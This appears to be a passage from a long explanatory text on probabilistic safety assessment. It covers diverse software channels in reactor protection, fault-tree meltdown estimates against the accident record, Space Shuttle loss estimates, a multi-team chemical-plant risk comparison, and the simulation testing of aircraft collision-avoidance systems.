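The first term on the right is what multiplication would give, and the second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative. Two programs from the same process therefore do worse on average than multiplication predicts, unless every demand is equally difficult.

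Suppose that 1% of demands are difficult and a version fails on each of these with probability 0.01, while the other 99% never cause a failure. One version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01², or 1 in a million. Multiplying their pfds would give 1 in 100 million, which is a hundred times too low. If the first version fails, the demand must have been difficult, so the second version's chance of failing on it is 1% rather than 0.01%.

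The result depends on how concentrated the difficulty is:

| Share of demands that are difficult | Chance that a version fails on a difficult demand | pfd of one version | Probability that two versions fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, a second version brings no benefit. The pfd of a single version is the same in all three rows, so it does not help an assessor decide which row applies.

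Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different development methods and so may find different demands difficult. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under the two methods, the probability of joint failure is

E(θ_A) × E(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures how much the demands that are difficult for one method also tend to be difficult for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the two channels fail together less often than independent channels would. In the example above, suppose 1% of demands are also difficult for the second method, but a different 1%. The two versions then never fail together. If half of the difficult demands are the same for both methods, the probability of joint failure is 1 in 2 million, which is still 50 times the product of the two individual failure probabilities.

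This is a good reason to make channels as different as possible, and Sizewell B's software and hardwired channels differ far more than two students' programs. But an assessor cannot determine the covariance from this. A covariance of only 1 in 10 million would use up Sizewell B's whole allowance, and measuring a covariance that small by testing takes as many demands as testing the complete system.

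Both models describe an average pair of versions, but a plant installs one particular pair (Popov and Strigini, 1998, *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*). That pair can be much worse than average, as versions 8 and 20 were in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

### Multiplying by a probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities for the two channels without assuming that the channels fail independently. It applies when channel A is too complex to be free of faults but channel B is simple enough that it might be. As in Rushby's argument about aircraft software, they use the probability that B is perfect, meaning free of any fault that could cause a critical failure. A perfect channel may still depart from its detailed requirements, as long as it always trips the reactor when it should.

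Let p_A be the pfd of channel A and p_B the probability that channel B is not perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The last step is valid because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on a demand gives no information about whether B has a fault. It does make an imperfect B more likely to fail on the same demand, because the demand was probably difficult.

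The bound also allows for the worst case. Suppose that A fails once in 1,000 demands, that the process used for B produces an imperfect channel once in 100 attempts, and that every imperfect B fails whenever A does, as version 20 did with version 8. The probability that the system fails is then 1 in 100,000, the product of the two probabilities. It is lower if an imperfect B sometimes works when A fails. The drawback of this safety margin is that an imperfect B gets no credit, even if it would work on nearly every demand.

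A finished channel either has a fault or does not, so Littlewood and Rushby define the probability of imperfection as the proportion of channels produced by the same development process that would be imperfect. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, distinguishes this proportion from an assessor's confidence in one specific program. The two can differ because the assessor may know things about the program that do not apply to others made the same way.

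The product of the two channels' failure probabilities covers only failures to trip the reactor. A second channel can also trip it unnecessarily. In a one-out-of-two system, the two channels' false-trip rates roughly add up, so designers have to weigh the additional false trips against the extra protection.

### Evidence that a channel is perfect

Testing can provide the evidence for channel A. Littlewood and Rushby think it is feasible to demonstrate a pfd as low as about 1 in 10,000, if the usual conditions for such tests hold.

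The best evidence that channel B is perfect is a mathematical proof that its program meets a formal specification, and good reason to think that the specification captures what safety requires. Tests without failures also help. If the final assessment reveals even one failure or fault, the claim of perfection no longer holds, and the developer has to replace the whole channel.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that assessors could credibly put the probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. These figures are therefore much less secure than a pfd from testing. A proof may contain a mistake or start from a wrong specification, and *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* adds that the proof tools may be unsound. Assessors could estimate these risks by counting how often properties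 that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting this information.

Tests without failures can raise the probability that B is perfect, but they raise it less if B's possible failures are rarer. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that B is perfect and believes that, if it is not, it fails on at least 1 in 1,000 demands. After 4,600 demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of perfection to 99.9%. But if B might have a fault that causes one failure in a billion demands, the tests would almost certainly miss it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior, then assigns the remaining 10% to such faults, and the probability of perfection stays at 90%. Zhao develops several versions of this approach and acknowledges that some give very conservative results.

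One remedy is to accept a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have faults but fails so rarely that they hardly matter. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to this case in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Let ε be the highest pfd that still counts as quasi-perfect and q the probability that B is worse than this. The chance that the system fails is then at most p_A × q + ε. Tests that cannot distinguish a perfect channel from a nearly perfect one become useful again, but ε has to be small compared with the requirement. If ε is 1 in 10 million, a value that Zhao uses in some examples, it alone could equal the whole pfd allowed for Sizewell B.

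As with flight software, a developer's record with similar products adds only modestly to confidence. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, point out that an assessor needs results from many products to judge how similar they are, but is more likely to have long records for only a few.

### Combining testing with proof

An assessor can also use both testing and proof to support a claim about a single channel, which again raises the question of independence. Suppose testing and proof each leave a 10% chance that the claim is wrong. The chance that both arguments are flawed is 1% if their flaws are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they are not.

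Testing and proof may rely on the same specification, even though they seem very different. Testers use it to decide whether each output is correct, and the proof shows that the program conforms to it. If the specification leaves out a dangerous condition, the program can pass every test and the proof can be valid, yet the reactor will not trip when that condition arises. ONR requires an independent examination, preferably using different methods from the developer's, which makes it more likely that somebody will notice the omission. But the examiners may miss it too if they misunderstand the plant in the same way as the developers.

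### How dependence returns through the assessor's beliefs

The product p_A × p_B is valid for known values of the two probabilities, but an assessor never knows them exactly. What matters is then the average of the product over everything the assessor thinks possible:

E(p_A × p_B) = E(p_A) × E(p_B) + Cov(p_A, p_B)

This resembles Littlewood and Miller's formula, but here the covariance is between the assessor's beliefs about the channels. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood what the plant needs. If they did, A has a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and B is imperfect with probability 1 in 1,000. If they did not, A has a pfd of 1 in 100 and B is imperfect with probability one half. On average, A's pfd is about 1 in 920 and B is imperfect with probability about 1 in 20. Multiplying these averages gives a chance of system failure of about 1 in 18,000. The correct figure, found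 by multiplying within each case before averaging, is 1 in 2,000. This is nine times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the developers misunderstood the plant.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that beliefs about the two channels should be linked only through causes that affect both, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. They therefore give these causes a separate probability, C, and make the pessimistic assumption that the system always fails if such a cause is present. The chance of failure is then at most about

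C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates for the two channels.

In 2005, such a cause defeated protections that looked separate. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but it could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. The mistaken test of a computer's health therefore disabled both the pumping and the warning.

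The strength of the claim that two channels can support depends largely on C. Littlewood and Rushby think 1 in 10 million could be plausible for shared causes alone. They recommend 1 in 100,000 to allow for any remaining dependence in the assessor's beliefs, in line with a limit then recommended for common-cause faults in Britain's civil nuclear industry. In their example, A has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and B is imperfect with probability 1 in 100. Multiplying these and adding C gives 2 in 100,000, which is 200 times what Sizewell B was allowed and 20,000 times the figure for the UK EPR.

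More reliable channels would barely reduce the total. If P_A and P_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. An assessor who accepted the more optimistic value of C would get a total of 1.1 in 10 million, close to Sizewell B's requirement but still 110 times too high for the UK EPR. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that either people should be sceptical of such extreme requirements, or the method is too crude because C combines real shared causes with the assessor's uncertainty about them.

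*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) does not assume that the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are independent. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000. The doubts of 5% and 10% add to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below the product of the two claims, 1 in 100 million.

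This result is valid, but the chance of failure on the next demand could still be as high as about 15%, rather than 1 in 100 million. Most of that chance comes from the remaining doubt, as in the worst-case calculation by Bloomfield and colleagues.

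## Reactor meltdowns and Space Shuttle losses: fault-tree estimates against the record

A nuclear plant's protection system can fail, but so can its cooling pumps, pipes, power supplies and operators. Regulators want to know how often some combination of failures would melt the reactor's core. Pumps, valves and other parts fail often enough that engineers can count the failures and use the failure rates to calculate how often the core would melt.

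Analysts draw two kinds of diagram for this, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Each path ends in a safe plant or some kind of accident. A fault tree provides the probabilities for the branches. It starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Chemical plants and spacecraft programmes use the same diagrams, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting them to AI.

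### A small tree with a common cause

Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years. It has two diesel generators, either of which can power the cooling system, and a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity. The core melts only if both generators and the steam pump fail. Each generator fails on 1 in 100 demands and the steam pump on 1 in 20. If all these failures are independent, the frequency of a meltdown is

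0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or once in 2 million years.

But the two generators may burn fuel from the same delivery, and the same technician may service both. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several supposedly separate protections together. Suppose a tenth of each generator's failures come from causes that stop both. The probability of losing both is then

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108,

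which is 11 times the earlier figure of 0.0001. The core now melts once in about 185,000 years. A third generator of the same kind would hardly help, because bad fuel would stop that one as well. The probability of losing all the generators would only fall from 0.00108 to about 0.001.

Knight and Leveson's programs also failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. But the experimenters could run a million tests, whereas operators rarely see several generators fail at once. The common-cause term, which matters most in this example, therefore has the least data behind it. Miller (2018), a safety consultant who used such calculations for ten years before giving them up, gives other examples in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*. Event trees for chemical plants often multiply the probabilities that gas detection, emergency shutdown and fire-fighting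 will fail, but all three may depend on the same maintenance policy and budget, or on one incompetent technician.

A tree also leaves out whatever the analysts did not think of. Suppose a flood cuts off outside power and disables the generators and the steam pump once in 10,000 years. The core would then melt about once in 9,500 years, almost 20 times as often as the tree predicted, even if every number in the tree was correct.

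### The Reactor Safety Study

Before the 1970s, estimates of how often a reactor might melt down were little more than guesses. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes one from 1957. Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, polled experts on how likely such an accident was. The Commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

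The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first attempt to calculate the probability of a meltdown from the parts of the plant. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. By then, American commercial plants had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. By the zero-failure rule, this record supports a meltdown frequency below about 1 in 43 per reactor-year at 99% confidence. The study's estimate was 1 in 20,000, about 460 times lower than that bound, so it rested almost entirely on the model.

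For the 100 reactors that Rasmussen's team expected to be running by 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The team thought that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. They calculated that an accident killing 1,000 people or more would happen once in a million years across all 100 reactors, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many. They put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction, which would give each reactor a yearly chance of a meltdown between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000. They conceded that they could not prove they had considered every important sequence of failures, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would change the result much.

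### The Lewis review

The study's executive summary drew so much criticism that in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated".

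Lewis and colleagues found some errors that overstated the risk and others that understated it. Rasmussen's team had often chosen cautious values for uncertain quantities, as regulators do, and had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident. Operators had improvised at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, after a fire disabled much of the emergency cooling. On the other hand, the study treated common-cause failures inadequately and might have omitted important accidents. Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed. Nobody could say how far the errors cancelled out. Some of the input data were poor, and some of the statistical methods were wrong.

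In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the study's findings might be right but said there was no way to measure whether they were. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, concluded that the main estimate was most likely 12 times too high and that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

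Lewis and colleagues thought the method itself was sound and wanted the Commission to use fault trees and event trees more widely where it had adequate data. But one member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence that meltdowns are much rarer than operating experience alone can show.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the criticism. In a statement to Congress in January 1979, it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said that it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie 1979). It let its staff keep using the study's probabilities to compare designs, if they took the criticisms into account. In a later history, the Commission wrote that some officials had wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and that the summary presented its low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified.

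### Three accidents, or five melted cores

Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. American plants had by then accumulated roughly 400 reactor-years, so at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the probability of a meltdown by that point was about 2%. But the study had correctly identified the kind of accident, concluding that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed substantially to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the Commission was paying too little attention to these causes.

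The second accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, destroyed a Soviet reactor of a very different design during a badly conducted test. The third began in 2011, when an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded most of the plant's backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. If the three had been independent, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in a given year, the chance of all three melting down in the same year would have been 1 in 8 trillion.

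The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. Five cores have melted in that time, three of them at Fukushima, which is a rate of 1 in 4,000 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives three meltdown accidents, or about 1 in 6,700 reactor-years. At that rate, a world fleet of about 420 reactors would have an accident every 16 years on average, compared with every 48 years at a rate of 1 in 20,000. Both counts leave out smaller fuel-melting accidents, such as those at the French plant of Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980.

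For a statistical test, it is better to count Fukushima once, because the usual formulas assume independent events and the three meltdowns had the same cause. If accidents occur at a constant average rate, the probability of seeing at least three in 20,000 reactor-years is:

| Assumed average frequency per reactor-year | Expected number of accidents | Probability of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 5 | 88% |
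| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 870 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1 in 760,000 |

The record fits the Reactor Safety Study's main estimate poorly but does not refute it. It fits the pessimistic end of the study's range much better than the optimistic end. The figure preferred in the industry reply is a twelfth of the study's estimate, or about 1 in 240,000. If that were the world average, the probability of three or more accidents would be only about 1 in 11,000.

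Rasmussen's team, however, assessed American water-cooled reactors of the early 1970s, and the industry reply was about the same study, so neither applies to Chernobyl. American reactors have now run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown accident. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time is about 22%, so the record is no evidence against the estimate and very little evidence for it.

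The true average is also very uncertain, because three accidents are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any frequency between about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 2,300 reactor-years. The average covers old and new designs, including plants that their owners improved after each accident. Reactors have run for about 6,500 reactor-years since Fukushima without another meltdown, but by the zero-failure rule this supports only a frequency below 1 in 1,400 reactor-years at 99% confidence.

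Designers of some newer reactors claim meltdown frequencies below one in a million per reactor-year. Nobody claims so low an average for the reactors that have operated so far, and the record clearly rules it out. But that record has almost no bearing on whether a particular new design meets the target. Confirming the claim from experience at 99% confidence would require 420 identical reactors to run for about 11,000 years without a meltdown.

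### The critics and the analysts' reply

John Downer, a sociologist, and M. V. Ramana, a physicist, think that regulators should not rely on such figures at all. Ramana argued in *Beyond Our Imagination* (2011) that severe accidents have developed in different and unexpected ways, so analysts cannot list every important accident sequence in advance. Downer and Ramana's *Empires Built on Sand* (2021) compared reactors with airliners, whose manufacturers learn from enormous amounts of service experience with designs that change slowly. The nuclear industry has far fewer reactors to learn from, and they differ more from one another.

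Downer's *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) examines how experts defended their risk calculations after the accident. Some said the calculations had not failed, because the wave was larger than the plant's designers had planned for. Others said that the Japanese plant was unlike their own, that people had broken the rules, or that engineers had since corrected the problem. These arguments are partly true. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, and had not raised its flood defences in time. But a meltdown probability is supposed to allow for unusual waves and for companies that ignore warnings. If analysts can excuse every accident in one of these ways, no accident will count as evidence against their methods.

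Analysts reply that an average over the world's reactors is the wrong comparison, because each estimate describes a particular plant, with its own pumps, site and procedures, and a well-defended plant may be far safer than the average. This is reasonable, but it makes each estimate nearly impossible to check, since one plant's working life is far too short. The estimates can still be checked together. If every plant had one, adding them up over the years would give the expected number of accidents worldwide. If that total were 0.02 and three accidents had happened, many of the estimates would have to be much too low, even if nobody could tell which.

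Estimates for a particular plant also depend on data from other plants. Miller gives the example of brittle fracture, in which cold or poorly chosen metal suddenly cracks. If this can happen at only 1% of installations but analysts average the recorded cases over all of them, they will underestimate the risk at those plants by a factor of 100.

The analysts' better argument is that the trees are mainly for finding weaknesses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* points out that they can also help people judge how serious an actual fault was. In the example above, suppose inspectors discover that one generator has been broken for months. Losing outside power then leaves only one generator and the steam pump, and the meltdown frequency rises about ninefold, from 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year. If the analysts have overestimated how often the plant loses outside power,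 both frequencies are too high by the same factor and the ratio is still correct. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines such calculations with engineering judgement in much of its regulation.

Comparisons still depend on a complete list of accidents. A tree that omits the flood suggests that the owner should reduce the generators' shared weaknesses. But when the flood is included, it causes about 95% of the meltdowns, so the money would be better spent on a higher wall.

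### The Space Shuttle

NASA had a similar disagreement about probabilities, but the Space Shuttle failed often enough to provide a clearer test. The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in his *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of such a loss ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher probabilities and the managers the lower ones.

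If the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch one every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman could find no good basis for this figure. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was necessarily very close to 1. He thought NASA was confusing how reliable the vehicle was with how reliable it ought to be. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and NASA's managers 1 in 100,000.

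Past rockets provided a better guide. A range safety officer, whose job included preparing for failed launches, had counted 121 failures in about 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 24. Feynman allowed for early design mistakes and the extra care taken with a crewed vehicle, and thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be achievable, but probably not 1 in 1,000.

The probability of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 0.00025 using the managers' figure and 0.22 using the engineers'. Challenger's loss was therefore almost 900 times as probable under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. Someone who had given the managers' figure a 99% chance of being right, and the engineers' 1%, should have given the managers' figure only about a 10% chance after the loss.

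NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 after 135 missions. If the chance of losing a shuttle were 1 in 100,000 per flight, the probability of two or more losses in 135 missions would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 100 per flight, it would be 39%. Two accidents were enough to clearly refute the 1 in 100,000 figure because it was so extreme.

After Challenger, NASA used fault trees and event trees more. In 1995 its contractor SAIC estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 130 per flight. At that rate, the expected number of losses in the 110 flights after Challenger was 0.85, and NASA lost one shuttle. The agreement is good but proves little, since even a risk of 1 in 500 per flight would have given a 20% chance of at least one loss.

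NASA later used the same methods to estimate the risk of the early flights. Hamlin and colleagues (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression by Flight*, took the model of the final shuttle and put back the weaknesses that engineers had since found and fixed. They estimated that the risk per flight fell from about 1 in 10 for the early missions to about 1 in 90 by the end. Most of the improvement came in steps, after engineers learned from accidents what to fix. By this estimate, even the engineers who spoke to Feynman had been too optimistic by a factor of ten, and the shuttle had only an 8% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely.

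The flight record cannot show whether the early risk was 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 per flight, because exactly one loss in 25 flights has a probability of about 20% in either case. The higher estimate relies on what engineers later learned about how the shuttle could fail. It is therefore better informed than the estimates from before Challenger, but it does not test the method independently, because the analysts already knew how both shuttles had been lost.

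Such models can be useful even when their totals are uncertain. For example, in 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck modelled the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry. They found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure, and they treated insulation breaking off the fuel tank as an important source of damage. In 2003, a piece of that insulation struck Columbia during launch and made a hole in a reinforced heat-protection panel on the edge of the wing, a part that their tile model did not cover.

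### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

These models can also be tested without any accidents, by having several teams assess the same plant separately. If their answers differ a thousandfold, at least some must be badly wrong. The European project ASSURANCE did this between 1998 and 2001, and Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe it in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

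The plant stored ammonia, a toxic gas, for a fertiliser factory. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and lorries. Seven teams from research institutes, consultancies, a university and a British regulator received the same documents, visited the site once and saw the answers to each other's questions. Each team first identified possible accidents by its own methods. All seven then assessed the same 11 scenarios so that the organisers could compare results. Six teams calculated frequencies, while the seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would require.

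The six teams' frequencies varied enormously. The organisers then had them recalculate with the same pipe lengths, operating hours and numbers of deliveries:

| Failure | Lowest and highest first estimates | Highest ÷ lowest, at first | Highest ÷ lowest, with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | Once in 50 million years; once in 2,500 | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | Once in 29 million years; once in 4,300 | 6,800 | 44 |
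| Break at the ship unloading arm | Once in 240,000 years; once in 170 | 1,400 | 620 |
| Break at the lorry unloading arm | Once in 6.7 million years; once in 270 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a lorry's tank | Once in 670 million years; once in 4.3 million | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes arose because one team had considered 10 metres of a pipeline and another 1,000 metres, and because some teams had ignored that certain pipes were in use for only part of the year. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute some of this to the teams having less contact with the plant's staff in the exercise than in a real assessment. For the lorry's tank, however, the common assumptions increased the disagreement, because one team's estimate rose more than six-hundredfold.

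Other differences came from the analysts' judgement. The teams took failure rates from different databases, and sometimes took different numbers from the same one. They also disagreed about which causes to include. For the lorry unloading arm, one team considered a mechanical break, a lorry moving off too soon, a defective flange (the joint between two pipes) and a badly connected one. It had general failure data only for the mechanical break and had to guess the other three, which made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. But lorries do sometimes drive off while still connected, and a team that leaves this out for lack of data is in effect assuming it never happens.

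The teams also disagreed about the consequences of an accident. Some took a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the surrounding concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team considered only a partly broken roof. The teams' estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate from the water if a ship's tank ruptured ranged from 8% to 60%. For still night-time conditions, their estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

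Experiments can reduce this kind of disagreement, although trials of how ammonia spreads cannot show how often a tank bursts. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* reports that 21 modelling teams, between 2021 and 2024, compared their predictions of that spread with measurements from field trials.

These differences would have affected decisions about the land around the plant. Under one Dutch rule, a new plant could not expose anyone living nearby to more than a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The five teams with comparable results estimated that the risk fell to that limit at an average distance of between 820 and 1,676 metres. These estimates varied much less than the frequencies, but still enough to decide whether a whole neighbourhood could be built. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the estimated number of deaths ranged from 20 to 2,000. Even the lowest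 estimate was above the Dutch limit of 10, so the teams agreed that the plant was too dangerous for its surroundings. The organisers had deliberately made those surroundings more crowded than the real ones.

The six teams also largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. All ranked the rupture of a lorry's tank as least likely, and most put a break at the ship unloading arm at or near the top. The seventh team, which counted barriers and had no way to allow for some being much stronger than others, nearly reversed this order. These results support the analysts' claim that frequencies are useful for ranking dangers even when their absolute values are poor, though the six teams may have agreed partly because they used some of the same data sources.

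Miller concludes from the exercise that such calculations are random within a factor of 100 to 10,000, and that companies should justify safety measures by reasoned argument alone. He also doubts the rankings, because so few large leaks are on record that chance could explain most of the differences between types of equipment. But the seventh team worked without frequencies, and its ranking was not very reassuring. A written argument that one barrier is enough also includes a judgement about how often that barrier fails, and that judgement is harder to challenge without a number.

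Lewis and colleagues' criticism of the Reactor Safety Study applied to other analysts too. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which the error range each team gave its own result was much narrower than the spread between the teams' results. A safety case usually contains only one team's calculation, so its readers see only the narrower range.

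## Aircraft collision avoidance: evidence from simulated encounters

A fault tree traces an accident back to failures, but two aircraft can collide even when all their equipment works. Large airliners therefore carry a computer that, as a last defence, tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks imminent. The current system is TCAS II (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). The United States has required it on certain commercial aircraft since 1993, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026). Its intended successor is ACAS X (the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X).

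Collisions are too rare to show how well either system works. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours, or one every nine years or so at today's traffic levels. The rate has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, but air traffic control, cockpit equipment and training all improved in that time, so the record cannot show how much of the fall is due to TCAS. The record is even less useful for comparing TCAS with a slightly better system. If a new system prevented a fifth of the remaining collisions, the world's airlines would have 80 collisions instead of 100 in about 870 years, and chance alone typically shifts such a count by about ten.

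Simulation therefore provides much of the evidence, especially for ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS in September 2018. More than seven years later, no airliner was using it in regular service, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

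### How the systems choose an advisory

Both systems give two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory tells the pilots that another aircraft is close and helps them look for it. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

TCAS II projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines. If the aircraft would pass too close too soon, it calculates what would happen if its own pilots climbed or descended, assuming a five-second reaction time. It picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, and then the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough room. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

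ACAS X replaces these rules with a large table of numbers. Its designers modelled how two aircraft might move over the following seconds, with random accelerations and random delays before the pilots respond. They assigned a large penalty to a collision. They also assigned smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, because pilots who receive many needless alerts may stop trusting the system. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to calculate the expected penalty for each action in each situation. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation in the table and chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty.

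### Encounter models and the risk ratio

To test either system, analysts need realistic encounters, so they build an encounter model. They search radar records for occasions when two aircraft came close, extract variables such as altitude, speed and rate of climb, and fit a probability distribution to them. Analysts built the models used with ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

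These models usually consist of two Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, with a probability for each combination. One network generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other generates the changes from each moment to the next. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would produce encounters that never happen. When air traffic controllers coordinate aircraft, analysts model their paths together. Analysts can sample paths independently for aircraft flying visually without a controller's coordination.

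The analysts then fly each sampled encounter in simulation, once with the collision avoidance system and once without it. They count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This lets the simulator treat aircraft as points, without modelling their shapes. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be an actual collision. The main result is the risk ratio:

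risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A risk ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.1 means it prevents nine in ten near collisions. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS reduces the risk about 8-fold if one aircraft has it (a ratio of 0.125) and about 62-fold if both aircraft have it and their pilots follow its advisories (0.016). The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, improved safety by 20% over TCAS II and issued 65% fewer alerts. If the 20% means a fifth fewer near collisions, a ratio of 0.016 would fall to 0.013.

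Katz and colleagues don't report how many simulated encounters they used to estimate the two TCAS factors, and detecting a 20% difference requires a great many. Out of 1,000 encounters that would be near collisions without any system, about 16 would still be near collisions with TCAS and 13 with ACAS X. That difference is smaller than the usual chance variation in either number. Out of 100,000, the numbers would be about 1,600 and 1,300, and the difference would be far larger than chance variation. If one sampled encounter in 100 would be a near collision without any system, getting 100,000 of them would require sampling ten million encounters.

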